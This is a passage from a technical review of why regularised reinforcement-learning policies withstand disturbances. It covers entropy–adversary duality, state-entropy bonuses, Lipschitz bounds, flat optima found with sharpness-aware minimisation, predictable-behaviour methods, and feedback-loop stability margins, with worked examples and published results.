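$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(a)] + H(\pi) = \min_q\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(a) - \log q(a)].$$

The right side describes a game in which an adversary sees the policy, picks q and replaces each reward r(a) with r(a) − log q(a). Because q must sum to one, the adversary cannot shrink the addition for one action without increasing it for another.

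Suppose two actions have rewards 1 and 0. The best policy chooses them in proportion to $e^1$ and $e^0$, with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. The adversary's best reply is q = π, which adds 0.31 to the first reward and 1.31 to the second. Both actions are now worth 1.31, so the agent gains nothing by shifting its choices. If the agent always took the first action, the adversary would add nothing to that action's reward, and the agent would receive only 1.

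This adversary is strange because it only raises rewards, and even the original rewards lie outside its set. Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine acknowledge in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that the policy is therefore not robust with respect to the reward function on which it trained.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, remove the oddity by penalising the divergence from a reference policy π₀ instead of rewarding entropy. If π₀ is uniform over two actions, the new objective is lower than the old one by the constant log 2 = 0.69, so the best policy is still 0.73/0.27. But the adversary now makes both actions worth 0.62. It cuts the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62. In general it may choose any cuts Δ(a) that satisfy

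$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{\Delta(a)/\alpha} \le 1,$$

where a negative cut is a rise. If the first reward falls to 0.5, for instance, the second must rise to at least 1.05. The policy then earns 0.65, above the guaranteed 0.62.

No cut in this example can exceed α log 2, however much the other reward rises. At a temperature of 0.1 the limit is 0.07, so a small entropy bonus guarantees very little. The choice of objective also resolves a disagreement about temperature. Eysenbach and Levine found that a higher temperature shrinks the set of rewards under plain entropy, while Brekelmans and colleagues found that it enlarges the set under the divergence, which agrees with the experiments.

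The guarantee applies only to the random policy. If the two actions have rewards of 0.5 and 1.05, an agent that always takes the first earns 0.5, less than the guaranteed 0.62. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* points out that many papers on maximum-entropy methods train a random policy and then test its deterministic version. Duality therefore does not explain robustness in those tests.

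The same paper gives a use for randomness that involves no adversary. A physician treats a patient who has one of two illnesses, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the patient returns until a treatment works. A physician who always treats the likelier illness never cures the one patient in five who has the other. A physician who ignores earlier failures can minimise the average number of visits, to 1.8, by choosing treatments in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, here 2/3 and 1/3. Maximum-entropy training finds this policy if the reward for treating an illness of probability p is ½ log p. A physician who remembered the first failure would switch treatments and need only 1.2 visits on average, so the case for randomness depends on the policy having no memory.

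### Changed rewards and changed dynamics

In Eysenbach and Levine's reward theorem, the adversary in a multi-step task has one budget, b, for the whole episode. At each visited state, Eysenbach and Levine compute $\log \sum_a \exp(r - \tilde r)$, where $\tilde r$ is the altered reward. The sum of these values over an episode, averaged over the policy's episodes, may not exceed b, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. When b = 0, the worst return over the rewards the adversary may choose exactly equals expected reward plus entropy. Each unit added to b lowers this guaranteed return by one unit, and Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) include the resulting −b term explicitly in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

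Altered dynamics are harder. The theorem gives only a lower bound, and the agent must train on a different reward from the one it is to collect:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\log r(s,a) + H[s' \mid s,a],$$

where T is the number of steps and the second term is the entropy of the next state. The logarithm requires positive rewards and makes the policy cautious, since a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 2 to 4. The entropy term favours transitions that are hard to predict, which an adversary should find harder to exploit. The proof turns the altered dynamics $\tilde p$ into an altered reward:

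1. Write the return under $\tilde p$ as an average over episodes from the training dynamics p, each weighted by the product of the ratios $\tilde p / p$ along it.
2. Take logarithms. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the product becomes a sum, and each step contributes $\log \tilde p - \log p$ as if it were a change of reward.
3. Apply the entropy duality to that change.

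The return under any dynamics in the set is at least $T\exp(J_{\mathrm{ent}} - b)$, where $J_{\mathrm{ent}}$ is the expected sum of $\bar r$ plus the policy's entropy over the episode.

The printed theorem omits the budget b, and without it the bound can fail. One example is a one-step problem with two actions, a deterministic next state and a reward of 1 for either action. The altered reward is zero and the entropy of the best policy is log 2, so the printed bound is 2. The left side of the theorem, return plus entropy, is only 1.69. Subtracting b corrects the bound.

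Whether changed dynamics belong to the set depends on a penalty, which at each step is the logarithm of the sum of $p/\tilde p$ over all actions and next states. The penalty is positive even when nothing has changed, because every ratio is then 1, so a small limit can exclude the training dynamics. In an example with Gaussian noise, Eysenbach and Levine note that an adversary who shifts the next state must also increase the noise, or the penalty is infinite. The theorem also assumes that the next state has finite entropy. Most robot simulators violate this assumption because their physics is deterministic and their states are continuous, so the theorem does not cover a heavier rod in such a simulator at any temperature.

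*Entropy Regularization Improves Policy Robustness in Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Acero and colleagues, 2026) removes one of these difficulties. It proves a lower bound for simultaneous changes to reward and transitions in continuous time, without the entropy term that is hard to compute in discrete time. The sets of changes it covers grow steadily with the strength of the entropy bonus. The guarantee also stays the same however often the agent acts, whereas T in the discrete theorem doubles if the agent makes twice as many decisions per second. In tests on queueing networks and market making with altered dynamics, entropy-regularised policies did better than both greedy policies and policies that occasionally act at random. The advantage over occasional random actions suggests that the benefit does not come from randomness alone.

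### Tests of the entropy theorems

Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated arm to push a puck to a goal, using the same code with entropy coefficients of 0.01 and 0.00001, then placed a short wall in the way. The policy with more entropy had learned many routes and often went round the wall, while the nearly deterministic policy almost always hit it. In another test, they moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps, and only the policy with the largest coefficient coped with the larger displacements.

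In a peg-insertion task, a search procedure looked for the worst-case shift of the hole for each policy. Both policies succeeded almost every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, and beyond that neither did. On robots with altered masses, maximum-entropy training with a large entropy coefficient did at least as well as two methods that train against an explicit adversary.

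These results fit the claim that more entropy gives more robustness, but they don't test the dynamics theorem closely. Eysenbach and Levine describe the pushing task as the standard one and don't mention switching to the altered reward. The many routes are enough to explain why some attempts get past a wall, without a hidden adversary.

The paper's test of reward robustness is close to circular. It scored policies on the worst-case reward r − log π, whose expected value is the ordinary reward plus the entropy. Maximum-entropy training maximises this sum, so its top score is unsurprising.

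A further test, in a two-dimensional maze, showed that where a policy is random matters as well as how random it is. The maximum-entropy policy acted almost deterministically near costly areas and more randomly where there was room, and it often got round a new obstacle. An ordinary policy with the same noise added everywhere also got round the obstacle, but the noise drove it into the costly areas.

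### Other penalties, other adversaries

Entropy is one case of a general rule. At every policy, a convex penalty equals the highest of the planes beneath it. Each plane is linear in the action probabilities, as is the effect of a change in reward. Subtracting the penalty is therefore equivalent to letting an adversary choose which plane to subtract, and the worst change in reward is the slope of the penalty at the current policy.

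Brekelmans and colleagues use this rule to work out the sets for a whole family of divergences. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst cut is

$$\Delta(a) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

so the adversary takes most from actions that the policy favours more than the reference does. The reference also limits what the adversary can take. No cut to an action can exceed α log(1/π₀(a)), which at α = 1 is 0.11 for an action that the reference takes 90% of the time and 4.6 for one that it takes 1% of the time.

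In a small grid world, an agent earned 5 for reaching a pill and lost 1 for stepping into water. Next to the goal, the hidden adversary reduced the reward for moving towards the pill and raised the reward for moving towards the water, until all moves were equally attractive. Stronger regularisation protected against larger reward cuts but lowered the value of the regularised objective.

Some other regularisers in the family let the policy drop an action altogether. With certain settings, the best policy becomes deterministic even though its adversary still changes the rewards, and the actions are then no longer equally attractive under the changed rewards.

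### Spreading over places instead of actions

All the penalties so far concern the choice of action in a given state. Ashlag and colleagues study a bonus for state entropy, the entropy of the distribution d(s) of the states that the agent visits. This bonus rewards different behaviour from a bonus for policy entropy. Suppose an agent can reach its goal through either of two equally good corridors, each 20 steps long. Choosing between them by coin toss adds log 2 (about 0.69) to the policy entropy at one step in 20, or about 0.035 per step on average. It adds nearly the full 0.69 to the state entropy, because the agent now spreads its visits over twice as many states. The agent can raise its policy entropy far more by randomising its actions within a single corridor.

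The hidden adversaries differ accordingly. Under policy entropy, the cut to an action's reward depends only on how often the policy takes that action in that state. Under state entropy, the average reward in state s falls by

$$\alpha \log\big(S\, d(s)\big) + b,$$

where S is the number of states. The places that the agent visits most lose most, so the adversary uses knowledge of the whole route. As α approaches zero, the set contains changes that cut no state's average reward by more than b. As α grows without limit, only the average cut over all states must stay within b, and the adversary may concentrate the damage in one place.

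For rewards the equivalence is exact. For dynamics Ashlag and colleagues again prove a lower bound for positive rewards:

$$\min_{\tilde P} J(\pi, \tilde P) \ \ge\ \exp\!\Big(\mathbb{E}[\log r] + \alpha\big(H(d) - \log S\big) - b\Big).$$

The set contains the dynamics for which

$$\alpha \log\!\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_s \big(d(s)/\tilde d(s)\big)^{1/\alpha}\Big) \le b,$$

where $\tilde d$ is the distribution of visited states after the change. Unchanged dynamics cost nothing here, unlike in Eysenbach and Levine's set. The cost grows when the change makes familiar places rare. Adding policy entropy at the same temperature leaves the set as it is and weakens the bound, though Ashlag and colleagues don't conclude that policy entropy harms robustness, since it often helped in their experiments.

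They trained agents to cross an empty 8-by-8 grid, with 25 training runs per method, and changed the grid after training. For each method, they chose the strongest regularisation that reduced performance on the unchanged grid by less than 5%.

| Change at test time | Result |
|---|---|
| A large wall | State entropy clearly best |
| Seven scattered blocks | Both kinds of entropy beat none, with policy entropy slightly ahead |
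| A moved goal | Policy entropy helped, state entropy helped more |

State entropy also did better than policy entropy when a wall blocked the puck in the pushing task. In Eysenbach and Levine's experiments, however, a maximum-entropy policy found a way round a wall in the same task. The walls stood in different places and the training algorithms differed, so both results can be right. Together they show that policy entropy alone doesn't reliably produce several routes.

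The comparison has two weaknesses. First, agents in the state-entropy group also received a policy-entropy bonus, because training was unstable without it. Ashlag and colleagues partly answer this by continuing one agent's training with state entropy alone. Its policy entropy fell sharply, but its robustness hardly changed. Second, on the pushing task they measured state entropy over the puck's position only, which prepares an agent for just the kind of disturbance that a wall in the puck's path presents.

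### Where entropy fails

State entropy is hard to estimate. The usual method compares each visited state with its nearest neighbours, and with n episodes and D-dimensional states its error shrinks as $n^{-1/D}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for the return. For D = 10, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many episodes. With few episodes per estimate, the bonus can even be counterproductive. An agent rewarded for the entropy of a single episode does best by taking the longest route to the goal every time, which visits many states but leaves no alternative if something blocks the route. In the pushing task, the advantage over policy entropy was no longer clear with four episodes per estimate. Performance without disturbances hardly changed, so only a test with disturbances reveals the problem.

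Entropy can also increase the risk of disaster. Suppose one action gives a certain reward of 10, and another gives −1,000 with probability 0.01 and 20.1 otherwise, for an average of 9.9. An agent without regularisation chooses the certain 10. At temperature 1, an agent with an entropy bonus chooses the risky action 47.5% of the time and incurs the 1,000 loss about once in 210 episodes. Ashlag and colleagues prove that the loss in the worst fraction of outcomes can be arbitrarily large for either kind of entropy.

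Their most general negative result is that a penalty must depend on the reward to match a worst case over altered dynamics exactly. If every action in every state earns the same reward, changing the dynamics can't alter the return, so the worst-case return equals the ordinary return and an exact penalty must be zero. But a penalty that depends only on the policy and the training dynamics doesn't change with the rewards, so it would have to be zero for all rewards. Neither kind of entropy can therefore match the worst case exactly. The need for a penalty that depends on the reward is one reason to regularise the critic, the network that estimates values.

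### Survival outside the set

Policies can also survive disturbances outside their adversary's set, because duality guarantees a minimum return inside the set without implying failure outside it. In the two-action example, lowering the second reward from 0 to −0.2 while keeping the first at 1 violates the constraint on the cuts, but the policy still earns 0.68, more than the guaranteed 0.62. The policy earns at least 0.62 for every pair of rewards with $0.73\,r_1 + 0.27\,r_2 \ge 0.62$. These pairs form a half-plane, and the adversary's set is only a curved region inside it.

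One policy may also have several valid sets of disturbances. Brekelmans and colleagues report that earlier work by Derman, Geist and Mannor assigned a smaller set of a different shape to the same regulariser. The policy withstands the same disturbances whichever set is used, so neither set can mark the limit of its robustness.

The experiments contain clear cases of policies withstanding disturbances outside the set. On the altered grid, the agent can never enter a cell that has become wall, so $\tilde d$ is zero there and no finite budget covers the change. Yet state entropy helped most against this disturbance. In one test, Eysenbach and Levine changed a robot's observations so that the button it had to press seemed to have moved. Maximum-entropy training helped here too, although neither the reward theorem nor the dynamics theorem addresses false observations.

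Such results don't refute the hidden-adversary view, but they show that it doesn't account for some of the robustness it was meant to explain. Its more distinctive prediction is that different regularisers should help against different disturbances. The grid experiments support this, since state entropy did best against the concentrated change and policy entropy did best against the scattered one, although policy entropy's advantage was slight. Other accounts, such as the link between entropy and flat optima, don't predict that pattern without a further argument.

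### A set for input sensitivity

A penalty on how strongly the policy reacts to its input most naturally guards against a set of observation errors. An analogous result holds in supervised learning. If a loss function has Lipschitz constant L and the inputs move by δ on average, the mean loss rises by at most Lδ. Adding δL to the training loss therefore gives an upper bound on the loss over all such shifts of the data, and in this sense Lipschitz regularisation is a form of distributional robustness.

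In reinforcement learning a wrong action also changes later inputs, so the penalty must be larger. The bound of Bukharin and colleagues on observation errors supplies the missing factor. Rearranged, it gives

$$J(\pi) - \frac{2\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, L_\pi \ \le\ \min_{\text{errors} \le \delta} J(\pi, \text{error}).$$

This has the form of a hidden-adversary result in which the adversary's set is known. A penalty of weight λ on the Lipschitz constant protects against observation errors up to δ = λ(1−γ)²/2. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, δ is 0.000005, whereas the noise in their traffic experiments is 0.1 or more. The guaranteed set is therefore far too small to explain the robustness that smooth policies show in practice. Even this guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the method of Shen and colleagues, because their method penalises sensitivity only near visited states.

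The bound cannot become an equality either, because with constant rewards, observation errors do no harm but the penalty on $L_\pi$ remains. The same argument rules out an exact match with any set of altered dynamics. A lower bound for altered dynamics is still possible in principle, but the entropy theorems don't provide one for a penalty on input sensitivity.

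## The view that flat optima and simple behaviour are the cause

Smooth policies withstand far larger errors in tests than their guarantees cover, so something other than smoothness may be part of the cause. During training, the policies may have reached solutions that tolerate small mistakes of any kind, or learned to recover from mistakes or to move more simply. In each case, low sensitivity to the input could accompany robustness without causing it.

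### Flatness in the weights

A policy network's expected return depends on its thousands of weights, θ. An optimum is flat if the return barely falls when the weights move a little in any direction. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that at such an optimum the return also barely falls when the actions change a little. They assume a Gaussian policy, which draws each action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta(s)$ and a fixed covariance.

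1. Shift the weights by a small ε. To first order, the mean action in state s moves by $\delta(s) = J_\theta(s)\,\varepsilon$. Here $J_\theta$ contains the derivatives of the mean action with respect to the weights, not the input.
2. Because the covariance is fixed, moving the mean by δ has the same effect as adding δ to every action that the policy draws.
3. If the optimum is flat to radius E, no weight shift of length up to E changes the return. Adding the corresponding δ to the actions therefore doesn't change it either.

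Lee and Yoon conclude that the policy withstands action shifts up to a size Δ, where

$$\Delta \le \|J_\theta\|\,E + O(E^2).$$

This gives an upper bound on Δ, but a guarantee needs a lower bound. If the weights cannot move the action in some direction, flatness implies nothing about errors in that direction. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) adapts the result for language models and supplies the missing condition that the Jacobian must have full row rank, so that some weight shift can produce an action shift in any direction. This version also lets the return fall by a limited amount, where Lee and Yoon require it to stay exactly constant, but it covers only single-step episodes.

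Many networks meet the rank condition automatically, because their last layer adds a trainable offset to the action. Raising that offset by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the action in every state, so a policy at an optimum that is flat to radius 0.01 also withstands a motor that always delivers 0.01 too much. Noise that changes from step to step is harder to cover, because a single weight shift always produces the same error in the same state. The argument doesn't extend to errors that no small weight shift can reproduce.

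Flatness also has a link to wrong readings. If the first layer multiplies the observation o by a matrix W, an error e in the reading acts like a change of the weights:

$$W(o+e) = \left(W + \frac{W e\, o^\top}{\|o\|^2}\right) o.$$

For the pendulum policy $u = -8y - 6\omega$, the reading $(x, y, \omega)$ is (1, 0, 0) when the rod is upright and at rest. An error of 0.02 in y changes the torque by −0.16, as if the weight on x had changed from 0 to −0.16. For a layer with weights $W$, a reading $o$ and an error $e$, the equivalent weight change has size $\|We\|/\|o\|$, so it is smaller when the layer reacts weakly to its input. Flatness and low input sensitivity therefore help together, and a study that measures only one may credit it with the other's effect. The equivalence holds for one reading at a time, because a different state requires a different weight change.

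### Tests with an optimiser that seeks flatness

Lee and Yoon trained simulated robots using PPO, with and without sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each update, SAM computes the gradient, moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that worsens the objective most, computes the gradient again there and uses this second gradient to update the original weights. In a navigation task, the agent trained with PPO alone took the shortest path, through a narrow gap between two obstacles. The agent trained with SAM avoided the gap and kept a wider margin. The wider margin makes an error less harmful, but it doesn't make the policy react less to a wrong reading.

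Lee and Yoon trained five policies per method on each of three robots. The table shows what percentage of their undisturbed return the policies kept, first for PPO and then for PPO with SAM.

| Disturbance | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 31 → 76 | 46 → 61 | 12 → 40 |
| Torso 20% heavier | 80 → 95 | 48 → 100 | 16 → 102 |
| Friction 12% lower | 101 → 100 | 51 → 78 | 95 → 101 |
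| Noisy rewards during training | 77 → 92 | 93 → 96 | 46 → 83 |

SAM also raised the clean return on all three robots, so the gain in absolute return is even larger. On Hopper with a torso 30% heavier, the SAM policies kept 98% of their return, while policies from RARL, which trains against an explicit adversary, kept 43%. But when friction rose by 24%, the SAM policies kept only 44%.

The theory explains little of this. It covers changes to actions, and for altered physics Lee and Yoon offer only the intuition that a change in transitions eventually shows up as a change in reward. Even for actions, the disturbances in training were much smaller than those in the tests. SAM shifted the weights by about 0.01 in training. Applied to the output offset, a shift of that size is a twentieth of the standard deviation of the test noise.

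Lee and Yoon provide a better check by measuring curvature. They computed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which shows how sharply the objective curves in the direction where it curves most. SAM reduced it from 15,193 to 276 on HalfCheetah, from 7,240 to 272 on Walker2d and from 131 to 81 on Hopper. The gains against action noise follow the same order, with HalfCheetah gaining most and Hopper least, but the gains against added mass don't. With added mass, Hopper's policies went from keeping half their return to keeping all of it, even though the optimum became only slightly flatter. Three robots are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern suggests that flatness explains resistance to action errors better than resistance to changed physics.

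The replication on a second algorithm, TRPO, is weaker than it looks. For altered mass and friction, the printed results for TRPO without SAM are identical to those for PPO without SAM, and most of the results with SAM match too, so only the action-noise results clearly add evidence. Lee and Yoon also did not test observation noise, the type of disturbance for which the Lipschitz argument's prediction is clearest.

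Flatness is also problematic as a cause because it depends on how the policy is written. For example, suppose the policy is $u = -ab\,\omega$, where the weights a and b have a product of 6. If both are about 2.45, shifting b by 0.1 changes the product by about 0.25. If a is 60 and b is 0.1, the same shift doubles the product. Both versions respond identically to every disturbance, but the second has a much sharper optimum. Networks with ReLU activations can be rescaled between layers in the same way. Comparing curvature is safer when both methods train the same kind of network from the same kind of starting point, as in Lee and Yoon's tests.

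SAM may also help when training data is faulty. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data* (2025) reports that SAM improved results for agents that learn from a fixed data set with random or worst-case corruption. As in Lee and Yoon's tests with noisy rewards, the errors enter during training, so the result is more about learning from bad data than about handling a new disturbance.

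### Exploration noise as practice

Most training algorithms add randomness to the agent's actions so that it discovers better ones. Every random action also knocks the robot slightly off course. The return depends on what happens afterwards, so training rewards policies that recover. A policy that has been knocked off course thousands of times in training may then cope with a push or a sensor error, whatever its Lipschitz constant.

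This practice also changes which solution training prefers. Suppose the return as a function of one action has two bell-shaped peaks far apart. One has height 10 and width 0.1, the other height 8 and width 1, with width measured as a standard deviation. Without noise the narrow peak is better. Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ multiplies the expected return at a peak of width w by

$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2 + \sigma^2}}.$$

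With action noise of σ = 0.2, the narrow peak is worth 4.5 on average and the wide one 7.8, so the agent learns to aim for the wide one. Exploring with noise therefore favours actions that can vary slightly with little effect on reward. If a policy explored this way, its resistance to action noise is partly a result of training rather than just a side effect.

Practice with random actions can't by itself explain Lee and Yoon's results, since ordinary PPO also explored with random actions and still lost most of its return under action noise. However, their networks learned the size of their exploration noise, although the theory assumes a fixed covariance, so SAM may have changed how much practice the policies got. *Robust Policy Gradient Optimization through Parameter Perturbation in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a cleaner way to separate smoothing from practice. It perturbs the weights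 only while computing updates, which smooths the loss landscape without disturbing the agent's interaction with its environment.

An entropy bonus encourages larger exploration noise, and Ahmed and colleagues found that it can also smooth the optimisation landscape. The duality account, which *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) also sets out, doesn't explain resistance to false readings. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) tests whether properties of the trained network predict that resistance.

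Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues used PPO to control two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. They trained ten policies at each of five entropy weights, including zero, without observation noise. The entropy bonus shrank steadily and vanished after a quarter of the training, so every policy finished on the same objective. Duality offers no guarantee for these final policies, because the last three-quarters of training did not reward entropy. The researchers then added Gaussian noise to the observations and measured the relative increase in cost.

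They compared this increase with two kinds of measure:

- **Norms of the weights.** The product of the layers' norms, a loose bound on the Lipschitz constant, gives a rough measure of input sensitivity.
- **The trace of the Fisher information.** This shows how strongly the distribution of actions responds to a change in the weights. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues use it as an indicator of flatness because related terms appear in the Hessian of the return.

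On Lorenz, policies trained with more entropy were more robust and had lower weight norms. On Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, robustness rose and weight norms fell up to an intermediate entropy weight, but both worsened at the highest. Less robust policies also had more states with a very high Fisher trace. On Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, the Fisher trace had long tails for policies trained with no entropy bonus and for those trained with the largest. Both measures follow the reversal in robustness, which is better evidence than a steady trend would be, because ranking the policies by entropy alone would have given the wrong order.

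It is unclear how well the two measures predict robustness. Their agreement with robustness appears in plots that group policies by entropy weight, with no correlation coefficient for individual policies. The measures also rise and fall together, so the experiment can't be used to choose between them.

The Fisher trace is an imperfect stand-in for flatness as well. For a single action with standard deviation σ it equals

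$$\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\frac{\|\partial \mu_\theta(s)/\partial\theta\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

Doubling σ cuts the trace to a quarter even if the mean action stays the same in every state. If an early entropy bonus leaves a policy with noisier actions, the trace falls for that reason alone. The formula also doesn't contain the reward. A policy may have a low trace because its actions hardly respond to the weights. In that case, a return that stays flat as the weights change is little evidence of what happens when something else changes the actions.

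### Predictable behaviour

Several methods reward steady behaviour, such as a robot walking with a regular rhythm rather than correcting itself erratically at every step. They are based on the view that simpler movements depend on fewer details of the observation. Robust Predictable Control (RPC), from 2021, limits how much information the agent's internal representations carry about the sequence of states. A representation that can be predicted from the previous one adds little new information, so the limit favours behaviour that the agent could have predicted.

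Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning (TERL), which You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, introduced, targets the actions instead. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \alpha\, H(a_{1:T-1} \mid z_{1:T}),$$

where z is the network's internal representation of the state and H is the entropy of the whole action sequence given the representations. Since H is hard to compute, a second network q learns to predict each action from the previous action and the representations before and after it. The agent then receives the altered reward

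$$r^* = r + \alpha \log q(a_t \mid z_t, z_{t+1}, a_{t-1}),$$

which is higher when the action was easy to predict.

The exact entropy would not measure simplicity. If the policy is a deterministic function of the representations z, the entropy is at its minimum no matter how erratic the movement is. The preference for simple behaviour must therefore come from the limits of the predictor, which learns a regular gait more easily than an irregular one.

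TERL is also close to temporal smoothing. If q were a Gaussian centred on the previous action, log q would penalise the squared change from one action to the next, much as the temporal half of CAPS does. But a real predictor can learn regular patterns, so TERL would penalise a fast but regular oscillation only slightly, while CAPS would penalise it heavily.

You and colleagues compared TERL with RPC, plain SAC and LZ-SAC, an earlier method that rewards compressible action sequences. They trained 20 policies per method on each of six simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid, a four-legged robot and a model of the Unitree H1. The table shows the average percentage of undisturbed return that each method kept across the tasks.

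| Disturbance | TERL | RPC | LZ-SAC | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the body mass | 75.5 | 73.7 | 66.0 | 69.7 |
| 1.5 times the body mass | 80.3 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 73.2 |
| Action noise 0.1 | 98.6 | 97.9 | 94.1 | 97.6 |
| Action noise 0.3 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 68.4 | 89.1 |
| Observation noise 0.04 | 92.9 | 91.9 | 83.9 | 90.7 |
| Observation noise 0.1 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 73.1 | 77.7 |

TERL's margin over SAC is six or seven points under the large mass changes but only one or two under noise. If TERL worked mainly by lowering input sensitivity, we would expect its margin to be larger under observation noise. At the highest noise levels, RPC kept a slightly larger share of its clean score than TERL did, but its clean scores were much lower. On the humanoid, TERL scored 479, SAC 317, RPC 53 and LZ-SAC 1, and the share a policy keeps means little when its score is near zero.

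To measure predictability, You and colleagues recorded the trained policies' states and actions and compressed the files with bzip2. TERL's files were the smallest. It is less certain that the predictability reward caused this. On the Walker task, raising α tenfold from the value used in the main tests reduced the file size by only 2%, and halving it took a hundredfold increase. TERL also adds an encoder that trains jointly with the policy and the predictor, which may account for part of the difference from SAC.

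LZ-SAC's results fit poorly with the view that simplicity brings robustness. Its movements looked more regular than SAC's on the Walker task, but across the six tasks it kept less of its return than SAC did under both kinds of noise.

### Telling the explanations apart

Only one of these studies, by Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues, measured both input sensitivity and an indicator of flatness. Lee and Yoon measured only flatness, and You and colleagues measured only compressibility. The flat or predictable policies they found to be robust may therefore also have been smoother.

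Neither a flat optimum nor predictable behaviour can be enough to make a policy robust to observation errors. The pendulum policy with the extra term $50(x^2 + y^2 - 1)$ acts like the plain linear policy in every true state, because the term is zero there, so its action sequences compress equally well. If the 50 is a trainable weight, changing it to 500 doesn't affect the undisturbed return, so the optimum is perfectly flat in that direction. Yet even at 50, a reading of x = 0.98 produces nearly full torque. The two policies do behave identically under action noise, altered gravity or a delay, because x and y remain the cosine and sine of a real angle. Differences in robustness to those disturbances must therefore come from how a policy acts on readings that true states produce.

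One could test the two accounts directly by training networks with a fixed Lipschitz bound, such as those of Barbara and colleagues, at several bounds, each with and without SAM, and measuring every policy's actual input sensitivity and curvature. The comparison would be among policies with similar clean returns. If smoothness is the cause, curvature should not help predict robustness once input sensitivity is equal. If flatness is the cause, input sensitivity should not help once curvature is equal, at least for action noise. A task that calls for a fast, regular gait would separate predictability from temporal smoothness, because its action sequence is easy to compress but changes sharply at every step.

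## The view that the feedback loop decides

In the explanations so far, robustness comes from the policy or its training. In the feedback view, it also depends on the environment. The harm an error does depends on whether it grows or fades as it goes round the loop between policy and environment, and the policy's sensitivity to its input is only one of the factors that determine this.

### Two policies for one unstable system

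Let x be the distance from a target, and let each step follow

$$x' = 1.2x + u + w, \qquad u = -k(x+n),$$

where x′ is the next distance, u the action, w an outside force and n the sensor error. Left alone, x grows by a fifth per step. The Lipschitz constant of the policy is k. A sharp policy has k = 1.2 and a smooth one k = 0.4. Putting the action into the equation gives

$$x' = c\,x - k\,n + w, \qquad c = 1.2 - k.$$

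The factor c is the share of an error that remains after one step. It is 0 for the sharp policy and 0.8 for the smooth one.

- **Random sensor noise.** Independent errors of spread (standard deviation) 1 add k² to the variance at each step, while c² of the old variance survives. The state settles at a spread of $k/\sqrt{1-c^2}$.
- **Worst-case sensor error.** An error of size at most 1 does most harm if it never changes sign. Its effects k, ck, c²k and so on then add up to $k/(1-c)$.
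- **Forces.** These reach the state without passing through the policy, so the two formulas become $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$ and $1/(1-c)$.
- **Delay.** If the policy acts on the previous reading, then $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t - kx_{t-1}$. Solutions of the form $z^t$ satisfy $z^2 - 1.2z + k = 0$. For both policies the roots are complex and have size $\sqrt{k}$, which is 1.10 for the sharp policy and 0.63 for the smooth one. A size above 1 means a growing oscillation.

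| Disturbance | Sharp, k = 1.2 | Smooth, k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise, spread 1 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| Worst-case sensor error, size 1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Random force, spread 1 | 1.0 | 1.67 |
| Worst-case force, size 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Delay of one step | Unstable | Stable |

For any given sensor error, the smooth policy changes its action by a third as much as the sharp one, but the harm doesn't shrink in proportion. It is a little over half the sharp policy's harm under random noise, and two thirds more than the sharp policy's under the worst-case error. The effects of random errors largely cancel, but those of a constant error build up, and the smooth policy is slow to remove them. The best k is 0.37 against random noise and exactly 1.2 against worst-case sensor error, so a designer who tests only with random noise will choose a bad policy for the worst case.

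Smoothness helps in the delay row, as it did in the pendulum tests of Barbara and colleagues. But the smooth policy also becomes unstable if the delay reaches three steps, and any k below 0.2 is too weak to hold the system even without disturbance.

Now suppose the system stabilises itself, with $x' = 0.5x + u + w$. The smoother policy, k = 0.1, does better than k = 0.5 under both kinds of sensor error, with 0.11 against 0.50 for random noise and 0.17 against 0.50 for the worst case. It still does worse under forces, but by less than before, with 1.09 against 1.0 for random forces and 1.67 against 1.0 for the worst case. Both policies remain stable with a one-step delay. Smoothness does little harm here because the system damps its own errors and leaves the policy little to correct.

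### Stability margins that nobody asked for

Control engineers knew of a case of incidental robustness, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), decades before deep reinforcement learning. An LQR is the policy that minimises a weighted sum of squared states and squared actions over time in a linear system. Both policies for the unstable system are LQRs. The sharp one is optimal if u² has zero weight, and the smooth one if u² has 50 times the weight of x².

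This objective doesn't account for faulty motors or delays. Yet in continuous time, an LQR that observes the full state keeps the system stable if the motor delivers at least half the commanded action, with no upper limit (its gain margin). It also tolerates a phase shift of 60 degrees, or a sixth of a cycle (its phase margin). The same phase shift lasts longer in a slower cycle, so a regulator that reacts slowly can tolerate a longer delay.

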